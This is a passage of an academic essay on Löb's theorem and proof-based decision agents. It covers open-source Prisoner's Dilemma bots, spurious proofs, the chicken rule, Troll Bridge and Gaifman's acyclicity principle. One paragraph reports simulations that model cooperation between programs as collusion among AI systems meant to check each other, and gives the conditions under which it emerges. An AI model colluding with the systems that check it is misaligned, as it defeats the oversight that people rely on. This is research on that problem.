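In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced some of these assumptions with proofs for one system, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions. They proved that E in this system is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is much worse than linear but good enough, because k eventually exceeds the sixteenth power of log k. They also checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The bound on E took up about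 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of code. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checked every proof, so readers have to trust only the definitions and the software.

They also settled the match between FairBot and CupodBot, which earlier work had left open. CupodBot is FairBot with the two actions swapped. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. In their system, swapping the names of the actions throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. If the budgets are equal, FairBot's search therefore succeeds against CupodBot if and only if CupodBot's search succeeds against FairBot, so the two programs choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

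By the same symmetry, two CupodBots with large budgets both defect. Each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Here "both defect" is the statement that is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it has a proof, and both programs find it.

Some matches remain open because it can take a long proof to show that a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect against itself. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so any such proof would have a false conclusion. If the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the program defects. A longer proof that it defects does exist, since one can check every candidate of up to k symbols and confirm that none works. The length limit resembles the deadline in "this sentence is not on the record by noon",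 which the agent can truthfully write after noon.

If FairBot meets a program that cooperates only because its own search fails, FairBot has to prove within its budget that a search of the same size failed before it can cooperate. Whether it can prove this depends on how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. That question is still open, so nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed have only conditional answers.

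Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with programs that can't read each other's code in full. Each program receives probabilities about which of eight programs it faces, and cooperates if the probability that it faces one it would cooperate with is high enough. With that threshold set at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, the kind of signal and an assumption about the open cases. Duclaux and colleagues treat such cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so they want to prevent it.

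### Endorsing what endorsement would make true

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, describe a policy that endorses a claim once it has verified that endorsing the claim would make it true. One of their examples is the claim that a system will not fail if this claim is made. By Löb's theorem, an agent that meets the conditions needs no special rule to do this, because it will endorse S if it accepts "if I endorse S, then S".

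This is sometimes harmless. If depositors leave their money in any bank that a regulator certifies, then "if I certify this bank, it will survive" may be true, and certifying the bank makes the certificate true. But depositors may also flee any bank that the regulator declares doomed, so "if I declare this bank doomed, it will not survive" may be true as well. A regulator that meets Löb's conditions and accepts both conditionals will announce both that the bank will survive and that it will not. Each conditional is plausible if the regulator makes only one of the announcements, but they can't both be true if it makes both. A human regulator would choose one announcement, but Löb's theorem does not allow for that choice.

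The hazard is greater when the agent's confidence comes from its care rather than its influence. An inspector might accept "if I certify this bridge, it is safe" because the inspector is thorough, even though certifying the bridge does not make it safe. This conditional has the same form as the regulator's, so an inspector who met Löb's conditions would certify the bridge without looking at it.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that a similar failure occurs in a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". With a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, even one that always cooperates, although earlier work had claimed that it would cooperate with that one. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is also provable, because its first half is false. DIMCID finds that proof and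 defects. So if it is provable that DIMCID defects, it does defect, and by Löb's theorem it is provable that DIMCID defects. The program's reason for defecting is technically correct but has nothing to do with its opponent. Decision theorists call a related kind of misleading proof spurious.

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor. Suppose an agent plans to build a successor that will act on whatever it can prove, and the agent first wants to establish that everything the successor proves will be true. If both use the same theory, the agent has to prove "if S is provable, then S" for every sentence S, and by Löb's theorem only an inconsistent theory proves all of these. The agent can vouch for a successor that uses a suitably weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian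 obstacle in 2013.

### Logics built to avoid the theorem

Many standard logics of knowledge and belief include positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it, and likewise for belief. This corresponds to known reporting. As Ahrenbach points out, these logics also contain counterparts of the other two conditions, so Löb's theorem holds in them once their language includes self-referential sentences. The usual logics of knowledge have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The usual logic of belief has the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction, but by Löb's theorem the agent then believes one.

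A defender of these logics can reply that their languages don't contain self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people do reason about such sentences, and that some of these logics include common knowledge, which is itself self-referential because it amounts to "S is true, and everybody knows this sentence". The point about people is good, but common knowledge is a weak example. Logicians have long used logics of common knowledge that are consistent, since that kind of self-reference does not produce sentences like C.

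Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop positive introspection. Both keep the axioms that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief, and that beliefs are consistent. In one, an agent believes S only if it does not believe that it fails to know S. The other requires only that the agent does not know that it fails to know S. In both, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, which is realistic for people but odd for an agent that can look up everything it has ever output.

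Dropping positive introspection is also not enough to make the logics safe. Ahrenbach shows that it blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but the four-line argument about G does not use introspection. Let G be equivalent to "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, G would be true, and then the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know G, and G is therefore true. This proves G in the logic, and one of the logic's rules is that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. So the agent knows G, which is a contradiction. Avoiding it requires giving up that rule, the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, or the sentence G. The argument does not apply to belief because neither logic has the axiom that whatever the agent believes is true.

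## Keeping one's own choice unprovable

An agent's outputs can include actions as well as sentences. Suppose a program must choose between two sums of money and first reasons about the sentence "I will take the smaller sum." If the program acts on what it can prove, a proof of that sentence can lead it to take the smaller sum. Some decision theorists therefore design agents that can't prove in advance what they will do.

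### Choosing by searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev described a simple agent of this general type in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His model is deterministic. The world is a program U, which runs the agent, a program A, and calculates a payoff based on what A does. A has access to the source code of both programs.

A is a proof-based agent. Using a theory such as Peano arithmetic, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes this action, the payoff is u". Once it has proved one for each action, it takes the action with the highest payoff. This is one way to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 for situations in which the world depends on an agent's decision, but not only through what the agent causes, for instance because somebody has predicted the decision.

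The theorem is supposed to describe what would happen if A took the action, but in logic, "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0" is true whenever A doesn't take 10, regardless of what the payoff would have been. A takes only one action, so every statement of this form about its other actions is true, however absurd.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the world U pays 5 if A takes 5, and 10 if A takes 10. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how A can end up with 5, even though both payoffs are easy to prove from the code of U.

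His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a sentence is provable. For each action, A asks the oracle about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and accepts the first one that is provable. Suppose that A asks about a payoff of 5 first for action 5, but about a payoff of 0 first for action 10. Then:

1. Suppose the theory proves that A takes 5.
2. The theory then also proves that A does not take 10.
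3. It follows that the theory proves "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0", because the first half of that sentence is false.
4. A asks about 0 first for action 10, so it accepts this payoff and never asks about 10.
5. A compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.

So if it is provable that A takes 5, then A takes 5. The theory can prove this implication, as long as it can prove in which order A searches. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves that A takes 5. Line 1 is therefore no longer just a supposition, and A takes 5.

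Every statement A has accepted is true. "If A takes 10, the payoff is 0" is true because A never takes 10, and A never takes 10 because it accepted that statement. Decision theorists call such a proof spurious, meaning that it assigns a payoff to an action only because the agent doesn't take that action.

The sentence "A takes 5" is a counterpart of the self-affirming sentence H. If the theory doesn't prove it, A finds the correct payoff for 10 and takes 10, so the sentence is true exactly if it is provable. A truthful agent could choose whether to write H, but Löb's theorem makes "A takes 5" provable, so A takes 5 and gets the lower payoff.

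The result depends on the search order. If A asks about a payoff of 10 first for action 10, it takes 10. It also takes 10 if it asks about 0 first for both actions and prefers 10 in a tie, but for a bad reason. By a similar argument, the theory proves that A does not take 5, so A accepts that 5 would pay 0. Benson-Tilsen proves that only each action's true payoff and the first payoff A asks about for it matter. Ties aside, an agent with two actions takes the worse one exactly when that action's true payoff and the first payoff it asks about for that action are both higher than the first payoff it asks about for the better one.

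The theory must also establish that A would find the spurious proof before the ordinary one. If it can't, the derivation stops at line 4. It has to stop in some cases, since otherwise the same argument would also prove that A takes 10.

### Valid proofs from a bad source

A spurious proof can also come from outside the agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, describes an agent that checks a proof it is given and, if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A second program, Q, searches for a proof of X, the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5".

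If X is provable, Q finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks the proof and takes action 1. Both halves of X are then true, the second because the agent did not do anything else. So if X is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore takes action 1, even though the proof is valid and the agent checked it correctly. Nesov commented that the only thing wrong with Q is that it ignores ordinary proofs and outputs only a preferred one. A source like this could lead an agent to take any action using only valid arguments.

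Slepnev warns that a designer could build such a source by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays out 10. The ordinary proof that 10 is better has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof does not. A program that looks first for actions with short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent would choose correctly, but possibly because of the same kind of spurious proof.

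### The chicken rule

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev presents an agent with a remedy due to Nesov. The agent again has an oracle for provability in some theory S, and it works in three steps:

1. If S proves that A does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes this action, the payoff is u". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
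3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which decision theorists also call "playing chicken with the universe". It makes sure that S can't rule out any of A's actions without being wrong.

Suppose S proves that A does not take some action. In step 1, A takes that action or another one that S also rules out, so S has proved something false. A sound theory proves only truths, so it never rules out any of A's actions. If A has at least two actions, a sound S also can't prove that A takes a particular one, because this would rule out the others.

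Under the rule, a proof that A does not take 10 would make A take 10, just as writing the self-denying sentence G makes G false.

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the agent takes either both of two boxes or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Slepnev's version, the predictor is always right because it predicts the agent's choice by running the agent.

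S proves from the code of U alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved some other payoff for taking one box, say $42. The payoff can't be both amounts, so S would prove that A does not take one box. A sound S never proves this. Step 2 therefore finds only the correct payoffs, and A takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The same argument rules out incorrect payoffs in the five-and-ten problem.

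### Soundness and consistency

Slepnev first wrote that a theory ruling out one of A's actions would be inconsistent. A reader pointed out that it would only be unsound, and the difference can cost the agent money. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, T is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Suppose A uses T in the five-and-ten problem and step 1 checks action 10 before action 5.

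T proves its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so T proves that T proves "A does not take 10". From step 1, T then proves that A takes 10, and therefore that A does not take 5. But T is consistent, so it does not actually prove that A does not take 10. A moves on to action 5, finds that T proves A does not take it, and takes it. The chicken rule makes A take action 5 whatever the two actions are worth, and here action 5 is the worse one.

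If S is consistent, it cannot prove that A does not take the action A checks first. If it did, S could also prove that this proof exists and, from A's code, that A takes the action, which is a contradiction. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, a reader showed that the second action needs the stronger assumption that S remains consistent after adding the statement that S is consistent. T does not satisfy this assumption.

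Another reader suspected a contradiction, asking how Slepnev could prove that A takes one box if no sound theory can. Only A's own theory S has to be unable to prove it. Slepnev's proof assumes that S is sound, which S can't prove about itself. If S is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms of set theory prove that it is sound, so they also prove what A does. In the same way, a second program can print G about the first.

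### Without an oracle

A real program has no oracle, and it can't keep its choice unprovable forever, because anyone can run it and turn the run into a proof of what it chose. But as Nesov argues in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), the program only has to avoid finding such a proof before it decides.

His agent A goes through proofs in order of length. In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary proofs about the payoffs have some length L, which does not depend on A's code. Combining a spurious proof of length L or less with the ordinary proof for the same action would show, in little more than 2L steps, that A does not take that action. So A first checks all proofs up to that combined length, and if it finds a prediction of its own action, it acts contrary to it. If the theory is sound, A finds no such prediction, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less, and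 A can safely act on the ordinary proofs.

The method requires the designer to know L. A reader objected that the number of proofs A checks is part of A's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs about A and so raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen in other problems and said one would need an upper limit on L that holds for every setting.

Nesov also tried to extend the idea to a harder version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is much weaker than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and see its prediction. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can expect this and leaves the second box empty. Nesov suggested that the agent should take both boxes whenever it finds an early proof that the predictor expects it to take one. This would keep the agent from learning the prediction too soon, and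 might make the agent simple enough for the predictor to predict. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov replied that it might be good to make all sorts of events unpredictable, as long as the agent can still predict them given each of its own actions. He left the formal proof as an open problem.

### Free will through incompleteness

Before A acts, its theory S proves neither "A takes 5" nor "A takes 10". One can add either sentence to S without a contradiction. In one resulting theory, A takes 5 and gets 5, and in the other it takes 10 and gets 10. Nesov saw this as a formal counterpart of free will, because the theory A deliberates with leaves each option open.

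After A takes 10, it can add "A took 10" to S, as in Nesov's picture of a theory that grows as the agent acts. The larger theory is still sound, so the chicken rule keeps A's next decision unprovable as well.

This account is compatible with determinism, because A's options are open only relative to the theory A uses. One might object that this openness is just ignorance, since Peano arithmetic also leaves many statements about whole numbers undecided, and no one would say that anybody chooses whether those are true.

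Nesov, replying to Wei Dai, suggests a further condition. An agent plausibly controls an event if it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given each of its own actions. By this standard, A controls its payoff, because S proves which payoff follows from each action but not whether the payoff will be 5 or 10. An undecided statement about whole numbers fails the test if A's actions imply nothing about it.

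Nesov soon came to think less of the construction. One could also make the options open by replacing A with an equivalent program that S can't analyse. But that would require finding every place in the world where A's decision matters, which was the main difficulty the proofs were supposed to solve.

### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. But the agent can still prove what follows from each of its actions, and it can learn afterwards what it did. Nesov points out that two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma also need such conditional knowledge, since each wants to prove that the other will cooperate if it does. The rule does make planning ahead harder, because if it covers Friday's decision, the agent can't prove on Monday what it will do on Friday and has to prepare for each possibility.

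A reader of Slepnev's post proposed a less strict rule that drops step 1 and chooses the best action among those that S does not rule out. Nesov called this fatalist. If S proves that A takes 5, then 5 is the only action left, and A takes it without comparing it with anything. The agent would be predicting what the laws of nature will make it do instead of deciding what to do. This is a good objection because Löb's theorem can produce exactly this kind of proof for a bad action.

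Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If S is sound, step 1 never applies, so an agent that judged each line of its code only by what the line makes it do would see no reason to keep it. Deleting step 1 would save time, but it would also change what S can prove about A and make spurious proofs possible again.

The rule is also harder to state for agents that use probabilities. Such an agent estimates an action's payoff by assuming that it takes the action, and this estimate is undefined if the action has probability zero. The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action with probability zero. But according to Benson-Tilsen, in one framework that Christiano and others proposed, this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

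Another suggestion was to assume a small chance that A acts at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev objected that this fails when the world contains several copies of A. In Newcomb's problem, one copy determines the prediction and the other takes the boxes. Suppose A normally takes both boxes, and each copy has a small, independent chance of acting at random. When the second copy happens to take one box, the first has almost certainly taken both, so that box is empty. Taking one box therefore looks worthless, and A keeps taking both. The method works if the copies share a random event, but then the designer has told A where its copies are, which A was supposed to work out for itself.

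### Searching from the best payoff down

One version of the proof-based agent has no separate chicken rule. Its designers describe it in provability logic, a branch of modal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". The agent starts with the highest possible payoff and checks, for each action in turn, whether the theory proves that the action leads to that payoff. It takes the first action for which there is such a proof. If there is none for any action, it moves on to the next highest payoff.

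A spurious proof can't make an action look bad to this agent. If the theory proved that the agent does not take 10, it would prove every payoff for 10, including the highest, which the agent checks first. More generally, suppose the agent acts on the theorem "if A takes this action, the payoff is u". If the theory is sound, the theorem is true, so the agent gets u. No action has a higher provable payoff, because the agent would have found it earlier.

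This agent may be able to prove what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, if it considers action 10 first, it immediately finds the ordinary proof that 10 pays 10. The theory can then prove that the agent takes 10 and not 5. This does no harm, because the agent has already found the best payoff. So an agent doesn't need to be ignorant of its choice, as long as knowing it can't count against the options it rejects.

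Benson-Tilsen proves that, for his class of agents, only a search that begins with the highest payoff for every action guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. He regards this search as a form of playing chicken. The proof covers only agents that have an oracle and know their own search order, so other agents may be able to avoid spurious proofs in other ways.

### Troll Bridge

Even this agent can reach a strange conclusion about an action that it would be safe to take. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents an example whose results he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the first version means that the agent's theory, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

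| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses, and Peano arithmetic is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses, and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent does not cross | 0 |

The agent searches from the best payoff down, so it first asks whether it can prove that crossing pays +10. If it can, it crosses. If not, it settles for staying, which provably pays 0. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The argument goes as follows:

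1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing pays +10.
3. Peano arithmetic then proves that crossing pays both −10 and +10, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But Peano arithmetic can also retrace the agent's search and prove that the agent does cross. So it is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

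So if B is provable, B is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves B. The agent concludes that crossing would be a disaster and does not cross. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the troll would not have destroyed the bridge had the agent crossed.

B differs from the spurious statement in the five-and-ten problem, where the theory proved that the agent does not take 10 and everything else followed from that. Here, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but it does not prove that the agent stays. If it did, "crossing pays +10" would be provable too, and the agent would cross.

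Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as though crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski does not object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its theory is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

One reader thought the reasoning was sane. In this reader's view, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and had better not cross. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish. If the player starts by assuming that only a fool would make the move, it looks bad merely because the player was not going to make it.

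The reader's defence is plausible for an agent that needs a proof before it crosses, but much weaker for one that weighs risks. Demski has a second version for an agent of the latter kind. This agent assigns probability one to whatever it can prove, and takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and does not cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

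Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10 points. The agent then expects to lose by crossing, so it could cross only because crossing had probability zero, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10 points. Even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would still give up the 10 points on the other side, because it is certain of the explosion. A sensible agent could admit that its logic might be inconsistent, consider this unlikely, and cross.

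Experience does not solve the problem either. Demski considers an agent that sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens, and a troll that punishes those random crossings. The argument still holds. He also reports, without giving the proof, that an agent that learns to assign probabilities to logical statements may cross safely many times, earning 10 points each time, until it finds the proof by Löb's theorem and never crosses again except at random. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing and earning 10 points if it starts out confident that the bridge is safe.

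The agent in Troll Bridge treats a decision to cross as proof that its reasoning has failed. Demski compares this with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. A proof-based agent likewise adds "I cross" to what it knows and looks at what follows. If it could cross only through a fault in its logic, then "I cross" implies such a fault.

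Designers need the chicken rule, or something like it, to block spurious proofs, but every version of Troll Bridge that Demski presents for a reasoning agent exploits some form of the rule. One alternative is to distinguish real consequences from spurious ones by proof length, on the idea that a spurious statement has a shorter proof if one first proves that the agent does not take the action. Slepnev objected that one could rig a theory to make the wrong proofs shorter. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges a proposal of this kind with an early form of Troll Bridge, in which the risky action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while the safe action yields 5.

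Demski considers dropping the chicken rule but thinks this would do serious harm, because spurious proofs are much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. Designers would first need another way to say what would happen if the agent took an action it won't take. Otherwise, he suggests, they may have to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that their agents will sometimes refuse to cross a safe bridge.

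## Excluding the statement from deliberation

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving what it will do. A milder policy lets the agent see a forecast of its own choice but not use the forecast as a reason for that choice. Gaifman (1999) defends a policy of this kind in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. He argues that a reason that refers to the choice it supports is circular in much the same way as the Liar paradox.

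### The Irrational Man

Mr. Z offers Adam two boxes, each containing $10. Adam can take only the left-hand box and get $10, or take both and get $20. Mr. Z then promises Adam a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Adam knows that Mr. Z is honest and reasons perfectly.

Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes. The bonus makes one box look better, because giving up $10 for nothing would be irrational and would therefore earn $100. But if Adam takes one box to earn the $100, he is acting rationally, and Mr. Z pays nothing. Adam might then try taking both boxes as the irrational choice. If he does this for the sake of the bonus, he is again acting rationally and gets no bonus. Whichever option he takes, he will immediately wish he had taken the other.

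Adam might conclude that he can't earn the bonus, and so take both boxes for the $20. But if taking both is the only rational choice, then taking one would be irrational, so it would earn the bonus. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if Adam has a good reason to toss it, he is acting rationally and gets no bonus. He would then do better to take both boxes, and the argument starts again.

In Gaifman's solution, Adam must leave the bonus out of his deliberation. He then takes both boxes because $20 is more than $10. The thought that taking one box would be irrational depends on how Adam is choosing, so it can't count as a reason.

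Some people told Gaifman that the game is inconsistent, because Adam does best if and only if he tries not to do best. Gaifman replied that this would follow only if a rational Adam could use the offer to get $100. He can't, so the best he can do is $20, and nothing stops him from getting it.

The counterpart of this puzzle is the Rational Man, in which Mr. Z pays the $100 if Adam acts rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. Gaifman compares this with the Truth Teller, a sentence that asserts its own truth. That sentence leads to no contradiction, but nothing except its own truth value could make it true or false. In the same way, the bonus gives Adam no additional reason to take the second box. Suppose the second box is locked and opening it costs $11. Paying $11 to get $10 is irrational, and Adam can't justify it by pointing to the bonus, because he would lose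 the bonus if he paid.

### Cassandra's two predictions

In Gaifman's next example, which has no Mr. Z, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 in interest. Eve follows the advice of anyone who has made at least five predictions and been right in at least 80% of them. Otherwise she follows her own inclination, which is to lend the money. Cassandra, who has been right in seven of eight predictions, warns Eve that Clive will not keep his promise and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

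If Eve refuses the loan, Cassandra's second prediction is wrong. Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, so by her own rule Eve should not have listened. If Eve lends the money, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89%, and she should have listened. The same thing can happen if Eve weighs probabilities. With Gaifman's figures, lending has an expected value of −0.86 if Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8, and +0.36 at a weight of 0.7. Refusing lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.7, and lending raises it above 0.8.

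According to Gaifman, Eve can't use an expert's advice to make a choice and also use that choice to judge the expert. So she ignores the second prediction, refuses the loan, and counts the failure against Cassandra only in later decisions. She may still take into account that Cassandra made the remark, for example by thinking less of an adviser who offers such useless information.

A drawback of this solution is that Eve has to disregard evidence about Cassandra's reliability while she decides. Anyone who watches Eve refuse learns that Cassandra misjudged her, and could reasonably wonder whether Cassandra has misjudged Clive too. In a probabilistic model, Eve has to treat the success of the second prediction as independent of Cassandra's record, which Gaifman admits is far from trivial.

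### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman writes every reasoned choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R". Under the first version of his acyclicity principle, R may refer to A but not, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A. The general version covers a choice among several options. The agent's reasons may refer to any of the options but may not depend essentially on the agent's choosing among them, unless the agent is using the choice to signal to someone else. This exception allows you to meet a friend at the airport just so that she knows you chose to come, even though she could easily manage without you.

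The difference between A and choosing A can be subtle. If Mr. Z offers you $100 to make A true, you have an ordinary reason to do so. If he offers you $100 for choosing to make A true, the most you can do is make A true in a way that convinces him you meant it, because you can't form an intention just to have it.

Any informative estimate of how likely you are to choose A refers to your choosing A, so the principle excludes it from your reasons. An estimate can also enter unnoticed. Let X be a choice and Y an event on which the choice has no bearing, such as something that happened yesterday. If the agent nevertheless treats X and Y as correlated, its probability for Y restricts its probability for X:

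P(Y) − P(Y | not X) ≤ P(X) ≤ 1 − (P(Y) − P(Y | X))

For example, if Y has a probability of 0.6 overall but 0.2 if the agent does not do X, then X has a probability of at least 0.4. Gaifman therefore requires an agent to treat its choice as independent of every event it judges the choice to have no bearing on.

Gaifman recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor has filled the boxes before the agent chooses. If Eve has seen many rounds in which people who took one box got rich, he thinks she can't reasonably claim that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he rejects the argument that identical twins should cooperate because each will choose whatever the other chooses. He would accept that they should cooperate if facts other than their reasoning showed that their actions are correlated.

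It can also be hard to say when an agent is still choosing. Suppose you have decided to take whichever option scores highest on a long calculation, and a friend who calculates faster tells you that you will take A. Gaifman sees nothing wrong with acting on this, because you have already chosen and your friend is only helping you carry out the choice. He treats coin tosses and gut feelings the same way, and admits that the line between deliberation and unthinking intuition is often blurred. The line is especially unclear for a program, because one could describe everything it does as carrying out a rule its designer fixed in advance. The principle would then exclude nothing.

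### What others can check and the chooser can't use

Gaifman thinks Mr. Z's bonus condition has truth conditions, unlike the Liar. Once Adam has chosen, anyone who knows his reasons can work out whether Mr. Z owes him $100. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing it was the worse option, he has earned the bonus. Only Adam can't use the condition, and only while he is deliberating rationally. Gaifman compares this with G. E. Moore's paradox. If a finch is in the garden and Moore doesn't believe it is, other people can state both facts together, but he can't do so coherently.

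The self-denying sentence G also has ordinary truth conditions, and other people can check it once the agent has stopped for good. But while the agent is deciding whether to write G, "G is true" amounts to a forecast that the agent will never write it. Writing G would make that forecast false, so the forecast defeats itself as a reason for writing G, just as the bonus does, and Gaifman's principle excludes it.

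The principle allows the agent to consider the reason against writing G. "If G goes on the record, the record will contain a falsehood" describes a consequence of an option, just as "if I take both boxes, I get $20" does. So a truthful agent has an admissible reason to leave G out, and the truth of G is not an admissible reason to write it. Once the agent has decided to leave G out, it is no longer deliberating about G and can report in other words that G will never appear.

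For the self-affirming sentence H, "H is true" is again only a forecast, so it can't be a reason for writing H. But "if I write H, it will be true" is admissible. In Christiano's game, where a program tries to print as many truths as possible, this is a good reason to print H, because doing so adds one truth to the total. The Rational Man's bonus can't give Adam a reason in this way, because it depends on why he takes the boxes, while H's truth depends only on whether a certain string is on a list.

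### MacKay's argument

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, gave another reason for treating the chooser as a special case. In a 1960 article, "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", he assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is fully deterministic and that a change in belief changes the brain's state.

Suppose an observer calculates from your present brain state that you will order tea, and keeps the prediction secret. The observer is right to believe it. But if you believed it too, your brain would no longer be in the state the observer used. The observer could instead look for a prediction that would be correct if you believed it. You would then be right to believe it, but not wrong to reject it, because rejecting it would leave your brain in a state that the prediction does not describe. MacKay concluded that no prediction has an unconditional claim on your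 assent until you have chosen. Afterwards, you can agree that the secret prediction was correct.

Critics say this argument commits a modal fallacy, a mistake about what follows from a claim of possibility or necessity. MacKay's premises may show that you can't both believe the secret prediction and have it be correct. But the prediction may still be correct, and you may be unable to make it incorrect. For example, the laws of nature may already determine both that nobody will show it to you and what you will order. Similarly, a truthful agent can't write G, but that doesn't make G false.

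MacKay's defenders can reply that his conclusion is about assent, not truth. This avoids the fallacy but makes the conclusion much less relevant to freedom. A person who is sound asleep can't correctly believe "I am sound asleep", but this doesn't show that the sleeper is free to decide whether it is true. The argument also works better for a complete description of your brain than for a forecast of what you will order. Believing that you will order tea changes your brain, but you may still order tea, in which case you would have been wrong to reject the forecast.

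### Betting on one's own act

Gaifman allows an agent to assign probabilities to its own options as long as those probabilities don't affect its deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a deliberating agent should not have such probabilities at all. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi distinguishes two theses. The weak one is that an agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. The strong one is that it should not assign a probability to any of them, although it can be certain that it will choose one of them.

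Spohn's simplest argument, published in 1977, is that an agent can decide what to do without assigning probabilities to its own choices. It needs to know what each option is likely to lead to and how much it would like the results.

He also argued from betting. Decision theorists often measure a degree of belief by the bets a person would accept. If you would pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, your probability for rain is 0.7. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs what happens when the bet is on your own act. Suppose a diner values white wine $4 more than red. A ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red gives her a profit of $5, so she buys it and orders red. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 gives her a profit of only $2, so she declines it and orders white. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases,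 so if she had a probability for ordering red that worked like her probability for rain, she would treat the two tickets alike.

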